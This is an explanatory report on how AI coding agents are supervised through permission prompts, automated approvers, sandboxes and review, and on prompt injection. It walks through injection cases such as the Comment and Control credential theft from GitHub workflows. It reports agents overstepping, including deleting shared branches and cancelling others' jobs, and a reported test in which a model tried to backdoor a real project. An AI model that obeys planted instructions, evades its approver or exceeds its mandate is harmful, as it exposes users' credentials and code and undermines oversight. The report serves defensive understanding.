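# Human review, sandboxing and quarantine for AI coding agents, and defences against prompt injection

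## How coding agents work, what goes wrong and where controls act

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent. A developer describes a job, such as fixing a bug, in ordinary English. The agent then searches the code, makes a change, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

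These abilities make errors more harmful. A chatbot's error produces bad text, but a coding agent's error can delete a colleague's work or send a password to a stranger. The companies that build coding agents have therefore added controls that ask the user for permission, use a second model to block actions, limit what the agent can reach, or hold its code for review. Each control acts at a particular point in the agent's work, which largely determines what it can catch.

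### From request to pull request

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a date parser that fails on leap years. The request goes to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that carries out its tool calls and enforces rules on them. The harness assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the developer's request. The model then produces either a reply to the developer or a tool call, which is one action for the harness to carry out, such as a shell command or a web request. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the Codex harness as a loop of this kind.

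The first tool call in the leap-year task might be a search for the parser's source file. The harness checks the call against its rules, runs the search and adds the output to the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer prompt. Later calls might open the bug report that a member of the public filed, fetch a library's documentation from the web, change a line of code and run the tests. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. A coding agent constantly switches between the two. The model never accesses the disk or the network directly. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model reasons at each step and the harness does everything else, including managing permissions and determining when the loop is done.

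OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so a person who wanted to check every call might have to review hundreds for one request. The prompt also keeps growing. When the developer sends a follow-up message, the harness includes the earlier turns and their tool outputs. Text from a web page that the agent fetched early on can therefore still influence the model much later, unless the harness has removed it to save space.

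When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to change the main code. Automated tests run on the proposed change, a colleague or another model reads it, and somebody merges it into the main code or sends it back. The edit is easy to discard until it is merged, but the commands the agent ran along the way took effect immediately.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

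All the text in the prompt reaches the model as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), so a stranger's bug report sits in the same sequence as the developer's request. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. If the bug report contains a sentence addressed to the agent, the model may act on it.

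Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for this problem by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and a carelessly written program passes it to the database to run. Programmers prevent this by sending their own command separately from the form's contents, so the database never treats the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the analogy can mislead people who design defences, because current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt. They predict the next token from all the tokens before it and have no separate channel for data. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes David C as seeing "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix the problem as thoroughly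 as SQL injection.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes training models to rank their standing instructions above those of untrusted users and third parties. This training makes prompt injection less likely to succeed but, unlike a separate data channel, does not rule it out.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, and direct when it arrives through the user's prompt. Kim and colleagues describe an indirect attacker as having no access to the agent and only leaving text where the agent will find it. Direct injection can happen even when the user is innocent, because an attacker can control just part of the prompt. For example, a developer might paste in someone else's error log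 that contains hostile text.

Willison distinguishes both from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something embarrassing. In his experience, developers who confuse the terms dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem, even though their own data is at risk.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

A lot of damage from coding agents involves no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated approver, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. The paper gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, with examples that come partly from an internal log of incidents.

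The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

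In an honest mistake, the agent has its facts wrong, for instance about who owns something. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the computing-cluster job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic does not say which of the four causes it assigns to this incident, and the first two are hard to separate. In its log, Anthropic attributes one deletion of remote branches to a misinterpreted instruction but still counts it as overeagerness.

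Prompt injection is the third cause. For example, an agent opens a web page to read documentation, and an instruction that an attacker planted there diverts it from the developer's task to sending project credentials to an outside address.

The last is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own and might leave a weakness in the code to serve that goal, without anyone asking for it. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) later reported that Anthropic's model spent 34 hours on the attempt, during a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Because of those test conditions, the incident is weak evidence that the model had a goal of its own. It is much better evidence that a test agent with internet access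 can affect real projects.

Some controls, such as blocking the deletion of a shared branch, work equally well whether the command came from a planted instruction or from the agent's own overeagerness. Anthropic makes this point about its approver. A detector that searches incoming text for planted instructions doesn't help when the agent is merely overeager, because there is no planted instruction to find.

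### Which agents are most exposed

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that exposes an agent to data theft, which is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. A single tool can supply all three, as in his example of a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports, read private code and open pull requests that outsiders could see. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since 2023, and says that vendors usually responded by blocking the external communication that the attack used. Users who combine tools themselves don't get this protection, because no single vendor controls the combination.

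Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without a person to approve its actions or some other reliable means of validation. Property C is broader than Willison's version, since wiping a database counts even if no data leaves the company.

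One of Meta's worked examples is a coding agent that can access internal production systems (B) and change them (C). Meta's design therefore restricts A by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. An ordinary coding agent on a developer's laptop is more exposed because it has all three properties. It reads public bug reports and web pages (A), can open private code and often stored credentials (B), and runs commands that may reach the internet (C). Removing any of these makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent that cannot read public bug reports is little help in fixing the bugs they describe.

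One weakness of the rule is that it permits an agent to combine A and C. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change code may do harm without ever seeing a secret, by altering software that other people will run. A defender of the rule could reply that a codebase people depend on is itself a sensitive system, so such an agent has B as well. That seems right, but it means that nearly every useful coding agent has B and C, and the only choice left is whether to restrict the agent to trusted text or supervise its actions.

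Both tests measure exposure to prompt injection, but the agent that deleted too many branches did so without any hostile text. Meta says that its rule is not sufficient protection against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

### The Comment and Control disclosure

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on coding agents that run inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs in response to events in a code repository. He worked on it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In his account, reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan says the agents all read GitHub data such as pull request titles, treat it as part of the task, and run tools based on it. Outside contributors can write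 that data, which puts the host repository's credentials at risk.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies the affected products as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The researchers obtained GitHub access tokens and API keys, which let their holder use a paid service at the owner's expense. All the elements of the trifecta were present, and the data left through GitHub's own comments and logs. Two of the agents started without any action by the victim. Copilot started only after a person assigned it the issue, but this gave little protection because the planted text was invisible on the page the person saw.

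All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic paid a $100 reward, GitHub paid $500 and, according to SecurityWeek, Google paid $1,337. Anthropic rated the flaw critical and removed one tool from its review agent. Google added warnings to its agent's standing instructions. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan objected that the agents still held powerful tools and secrets in the same place where they processed strangers' text, though he had not fully tested Anthropic's agent after the fix.

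The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic received the bug report in October 2025, paid a bounty in November and revised its documentation. None of the three companies issued a security advisory or a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws that automatic scanners rely on. Teams running an older version therefore had no routine way to learn about the problem.

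The weakness extends beyond three products. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu et al., 2026), which Guan co-wrote, identified 4,174 GitHub workflows that an outsider could hijack. That figure does not show how many have been attacked. The researchers reported their findings to the affected vendors and received acknowledgements, fixes and rewards. Microsoft separately found that Claude Code's GitHub Action could expose secrets when it processed untrusted content.

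### Where the controls sit

On the leap-year task, controls can first be applied between a tool's output and the model. An injection detector can scan the bug report before it enters the prompt, and quarantine can keep the report away from any model that can take actions. These controls address planted text but not an agent's own bad judgement.

Controls can next act after the model has produced a tool call and before the harness runs it. Either the user approves or rejects the call through a permission prompt, or an automated approver decides for them. Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural control point because the agent's actions pass through it. Approval can stop a dangerous action whatever its cause, if the user or automated approver recognises the danger.

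A sandbox limits which files, networks and processes the agent can reach when a command runs. These limits don't depend on judging whether the command is safe. According to the Frontier Model Forum's brief, the same prompt injection may do little to a tightly sandboxed agent with few permissions, yet leak data from one with broad access to files and credentials.

Pull request review comes last and covers only what the agent proposes to merge. Other controls sometimes rely on it. Anthropic, for example, lets its agent edit files inside the project without approval, partly because developers can inspect those edits later through version control. Review before merging would have come too late to stop the Comment and Control attacks, because the credentials leaked as soon as the agent posted its output. Asking the user would not have helped with the two agents that started automatically, because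 no user was present. Giving a review agent fewer tools and only the secrets it needed was the more promising remedy.

### Counting a check's errors

Detectors, approvers and human reviewers can all make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous items that a check lets through. The false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it blocks. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It differs from the miss rate because an injection can get past a detector and still fail to influence the agent.

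Anthropic published both error rates for its automated approver. Out of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the approver let through 17%, or about 9. Out of 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work, it wrongly blocked 0.4%, or 40.

The percentages have different denominators, so they are easy to misread. If an agent made 10,000 harmless tool calls and 10 dangerous ones, an approver with Anthropic's rates would stop about 8 of the dangerous calls, miss about 2 and block 40 harmless ones. Five of every six blocked calls would be harmless, even though the false alarm rate is below half a percent. The figure of 10 is invented, because neither rate measures how often dangerous actions occur.

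The sample is also small. With nine misses in 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

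## Asking the user before each action

The simplest control on a coding agent is a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says that Claude Code could at first only read files by default, and asked before it changed anything or ran a command, apart from a few safe commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this was workable only because most Claude Code users are developers, who can read a shell command and know what it would delete. For Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, Anthropic relied on fixed limits instead, because it didn't expect those users to judge shell commands.

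### What triggers a prompt and what an answer permits

In the leap-year task, the agent can search the code and open the parser's source file without approval, because the harness treats these actions as read-only. Before the agent runs the tests, the harness pauses and shows the user the command. An example prompt for `npm test` in Anthropic's documentation gives the user four options: allow the command once, allow it and later commands that begin the same way, allow it and let the automated approver make later decisions, or refuse it. A user who refuses can add a comment explaining why, which the agent receives before it continues.

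When a user approves a command and allows later ones that begin the same way, the harness saves this standing approval as an allow rule that covers future sessions anywhere in the same repository. A standing approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends.

Users can also write rules by hand. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule.

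The harness enforces these rules, so they still apply when a planted instruction misleads the model. However, each rule matches the text of a command, and a differently worded command can often run the same program. Anthropic's documentation warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Allow rules can also permit more than their authors realise. Allowing every command that begins with `python`, rather than one specific test command, permits almost anything, because Python can run whatever program the agent writes.

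Anthropic also offers permission modes, which set how much the agent can do without asking. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most edits, shell commands and network requests. In another mode, it can edit project files freely but still asks before running most commands. Bypass mode turns off nearly all prompts, though deny rules still apply, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated environment where the agent can't cause damage. In auto mode, the automated approver decides in the user's place. Auto mode is now the default for terminal sessions on every plan, so new users see far fewer prompts than the users covered by the figures below.

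In its default mode, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands in a sandbox without asking the user. It asks only before going outside those limits (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, it would have asked before 720 of 10,000 actions. At that rate, a turn with 300 tool calls would produce about 22 prompts.

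An approval prompt can't protect against anything that happens before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's own files trigger code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading those files. An approval setting may also not do what its name suggests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that Anthropic's Claude assistant sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user, even under the setting "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft this way.

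### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer more permission prompts. Anthropic says it appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Anthropic first reported that users approved about 93% of prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97% and suggested that many users were approving prompts by reflex.

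The approval rate alone doesn't support that inference. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts should be refused. A perfect reviewer and one who refuses 30 prompts at random would both approve 97%, but the random reviewer would catch only about one of the bad prompts. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because a better model that proposes fewer bad actions would also raise the approval rate.

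Settings files are better evidence that users have given up on checking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a shell allow rule by hand, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have nearly equivalent rules for programs such as Python. Its wording is unclear, but if those are shares of all active users, almost all users with a handmade rule let the agent run arbitrary code, and if they are shares of only the users with a rule, about half do.

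Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run in the isolated environments that Anthropic recommends for bypass mode, where skipping the prompts is reasonable.

OpenAI saw similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority of users" who allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person had given standing approval to a command that starts another Codex session with protections turned off. Others switched to Full Access mode, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts, or approved commands they didn't fully understand.

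*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports of agents harming users' files partly to weak user review. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision; some reports involved both. The sample contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

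An approval can also mean different things to different people. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions about permissions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Time pressure affected how closely they checked. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A tool that turned ten hurried approvals into a permanent rule would go against this advice.

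### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured attention directly by showing people a request it knew to be dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which ran in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

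The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). The automated approver blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the approver blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the approver had allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Approver blocked | Approver allowed | Total |
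|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance is a minor concern, and the 95% confidence interval for the human figure is roughly 12% to 16%. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring both the tester and the approver to allow a command would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the approver alone.

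Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the approver's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue among people using coding agents. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, not the same person early and late. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quick and careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to swap the prompt.

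Other parts of the design limit what we can conclude from the 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped it. A developer with access to a live customer database has a much stronger reason to read the prompt. Knowing about the evaluation could have made testers more careful or led them to assume that nothing in the environment could do real harm.

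The dangerous command was also substituted for the agent's own. Real overeager actions tend to look like a natural next step, which may make them harder to spot. The approver missed 11% of the commands in this study, compared with 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test. Employees had refused some of those real actions, so people sometimes catch them in their own work.

The comparison also counts only actions that were wrongly approved. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the approver in this study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, since it commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made the approver the default.

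Still, these problems would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 percentage points. It seems safe to conclude that the approver catches more than people who click through prompts on a project they don't care about. The study is much weaker evidence about careful developers. Anthropic itself called the automated approver "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

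### Why other studies find better reviewers

Two independent experiments found much higher rates of refusal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's stated restrictions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 US adults from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task.

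| Study | People who saw an ordinary prompt | Bad requests per person | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 34 adults outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The participants in the smaller studies had little to do except review, and saw bad requests constantly. Someone who has just refused one request has reason to check the next one carefully. Anthropic's testers were trying to get through coding work and saw a single dangerous prompt, which is closer to ordinary use. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation would become the main risk where violations are rare.

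The studies also differ in which agent actions they counted as bad. In Yan's per-action group, 30 of 34 people let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which would do little harm, while only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. None of these percentages is a general measure of human oversight.

### What the prompt shows

Reviewers also do better when the prompt gives them useful information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the reader less than a preview of edits or a written plan would. For example, a short command that runs a script looks routine, even though the script could do almost anything.

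Hossain and colleagues tested whether people approve fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gives them better information. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%. Adding the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth version reorganised the same facts around the consequence of the action, which reduced approvals to 24.2%. This last reduction is uncertain because its estimated range includes no effect, but the benefit of giving people more information is clearer.

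Earlier steps matter because an action that looks harmless on its own can complete a forbidden task. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to object.

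Better prompts take longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the consequence version, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. At 33 seconds each, the 22 prompts in the earlier Codex calculation would take 12 minutes for a single turn. Few developers would accept that for routine work, so detailed prompts make sense only if they are infrequent.

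### Reviewing plans and interrupting the agent

People examine some requests much more closely than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and 3% of its permission prompts. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal but normally can't edit the source until the user approves it. Once the agent presents the plan, the user can let it proceed with the automated approver, check each edit by hand, or send the plan back for more work.

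A plan is easier to judge than an isolated command because it states what the agent intends to achieve. The user also sees it before work starts, when changing direction is easy. The 39% shows that many users read plans and disagree with them, but it isn't a rate of catching dangerous actions, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. Plan approval is also limited because the agent may encounter a planted instruction or an unexpected error after the user has agreed to the plan.

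Experienced Claude Code users rely on automatic approval more than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted rose with experience from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

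That's plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of better safety. A user who approves each step has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse instead. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the reasons The Decoder lists is specifically about stopping a dangerous action. An interruption may also come too late, since a deletion takes a fraction of a second.

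Data from outside Anthropic shows a similar rate of interruption. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, usually by correcting the agent or reporting failures. These developers may not be typical, but they were clearly paying attention to the agent's results. That attention helps them fix faulty code, but it can't undo the leak of a password.

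Another way to reduce prompts is to have users decide in advance. Yan tested this by letting one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions still required a permission prompt. The share of unwanted actions it stopped was 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action individually. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's explicit approval. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later without random assignment, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that setting rules in advance does not protect users who choose "ask" for most of them.

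### What six national agencies ask of human approval

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, published as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers AI agents in general. Its main requests about human approval are these:

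- System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.
- A person should approve high-impact actions before they run, especially where an error would be costly, as with system resets, sending data out over the network or deleting critical records.
- The system should hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it.
- The organisation should make clear who is responsible when the system causes harm.

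The agencies want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. They don't call for a prompt before every action. They suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a human as well when the stakes are high. They also want people to be able to watch and interrupt the agent as it works. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many coding agents that hold production credentials.

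Applying the guidance to coding takes some judgement, because even fetching a library's documentation sends a request over the network. Asking the user to approve every such request would again produce enough prompts to wear people down. An operator could let the agent contact known documentation sites without asking, and require approval only for uploads and unfamiliar destinations.

Anthropic's position is closer to the agencies' than its criticism of prompts might suggest. It opposes rules that would require approval for every action, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. If users no longer see routine requests, a larger share of the remaining requests will be ones they should refuse, and they will have more time for each. Those conditions are closer to the ones in the experiments where people stopped about half of the bad requests or more.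 Neither Anthropic's study nor the two smaller ones tested developers who saw only occasional, serious prompts about their own systems, so it remains a reasonable guess that they would stop a larger share of the bad requests they see.

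## Automated reviewers that approve or block actions

Anthropic and OpenAI both released automated approvers in spring 2026. Claude Code's auto mode checks most actions that could do damage, while Codex's Auto-review checks only requests to leave a sandbox. Both are language models, so they can compare a command with what the user asked for, which a fixed rule can't do. They can also misjudge what the user meant, and most of the published evidence is about how often they do.

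### Which actions auto mode checks

Many tool calls never reach auto mode's approver, which Anthropic calls the classifier, because the harness applies the user's own rules first. Deny and ask rules work as usual, but while auto mode is on, the harness ignores any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that covers every `python` command. Anthropic explains that these rules would otherwise let the commands most capable of causing damage bypass the classifier. Narrow allow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still let a command run without a check, but users can suspend these too if they want the classifier to check every shell command.

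Anthropic's harness then lets through file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder, except for changes to a set of protected files. It sends those changes to the classifier even when an allow rule matches. It also sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

In the leap-year task, the agent could find the date parser and fix it without any check. The classifier would check the request for the library's documentation. It would also check the test command, unless the user had a narrow rule for it.

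### What the classifier receives

The classifier gets the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes all tool output and everything the agent wrote about its own actions.

Anthropic removes the agent's commentary from the classifier's input so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and a classifier that read this might accept it. Removing tool outputs keeps planted text away from the classifier, which can often judge an action without them. For example, sending the project's passwords to an outside address conflicts with the user's wishes whatever prompted it.

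This leaves the classifier short of information. If a user says "cancel my job", for example, it can't distinguish a job ID the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing two alternatives. Adding the agent's commentary and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only tool calls gave the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

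Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. The harness gathers these facts itself, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

### How the classifier decides

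The March design uses the same model for two passes. The first is a fast filter that answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the filter does not flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same input and reasons step by step before deciding.

This arrangement saves money because most actions pass the filter and skip the slower reasoning. The second pass also costs less because only the final instruction changes, so the model can reuse nearly all the processing from the first.

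The model compares the action with a list of block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it. In March, Anthropic had more than twenty default block rules in four groups:

- **Destroying data or sending it out:** deleting cloud storage in bulk, overwriting a branch's shared history (a "force push") or sending internal data to an outside service.
- **Weakening security:** turning off logging, setting up lasting access to a machine or changing the agent's own permissions.
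- **Trusting unknown sources and services:** running code from an outside repository, searching for usable credentials or sending data to a service the user never named.
- **Bypassing review or affecting other people:** deploying to production, skipping a safety check or changing jobs the agent didn't create.

By late November, Anthropic's list had grown to more than 40 kinds of blocked action, including merging a pull request that no human has approved and disabling a test that guards a security feature. At least one rule became looser. In March the classifier blocked uploads straight to a project's main branch, but by November it allowed them by default in the repository the agent was working on. Teams that want a person to review these uploads first now depend on the repository's own protections or on an ask rule.

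Anthropic uses the term "hard deny" for a block rule that a user's request can't override. The built-in hard deny covers sending private data out, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Most other block rules give way to a listed exception or an explicit request. The request has to describe the action itself, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force push but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

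The classifier treats any destination outside the project and its configured remote repositories as external until the user or an administrator lists it as trusted. It ignores any such list in the project's own settings files, because a hostile repository could otherwise list its own server as trusted.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent decides that the reason for waiting has passed. The limit exists only in the transcript, so it can be lost if the harness drops the user's message when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always apply.

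### When an agent delegates work

Coding agents often hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions. The main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's transcript, so every delegated task looks authorised to a classifier that relies on user messages.

The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with the user's real request, and can refuse it. It also checks the subagent's actions as they happen. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the whole record, because a harmless task can go wrong if the subagent reads planted text. If it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the subagent's report. The main agent still receives the report and may ignore the warning, but the classifier still checks the main agent's later actions.

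### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. The user isn't interrupted, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, which matters in a session that runs for hours.

After 3 consecutive refusals or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Isolated false alarms would rarely trigger the pause. If 0.4% of harmless calls were refused at random, an agent would need to make about 5,000 harmless calls to reach 20 refusals, and three refusals in a row would almost never happen.

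In practice, however, false alarms aren't random. A classifier that doesn't recognise a company's internal server may block every attempt to reach it. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks this kind of context, so reaching the limit on blocks isn't good evidence that an agent has misbehaved.

In March, Anthropic ended an unattended run when it reached the limit, since nobody was there to ask. By November, the harness instead refused the action and let the agent continue. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also removes a firm stop for an agent that is going wrong. If the classifier returns no answer, the harness blocks the action.

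### From research preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan. Anthropic added the Pro plan in May and opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and on 28 September extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and through every cloud provider. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode unless the user chooses otherwise, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

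Anthropic based the August decision partly on its study of 1,053 testers. It also hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack auto mode with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across the test sets fell from 12% to 7%.

The classifier has changed in other ways since March. It originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Code now defaults to Sonnet 5 when it makes its own classifier requests. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers instead check actions as part of the main agent's model requests. Since 23 September, the server-side version has also checked read-only and sandboxed shell commands. The error rates Anthropic published in March therefore describe an earlier version of the product.

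### The March error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three collections of actions. The first held 10,000 real tool calls from employees and was used to measure false alarms. The second held the 52 real overeager actions described earlier. The third held 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised.

| | Fast filter alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
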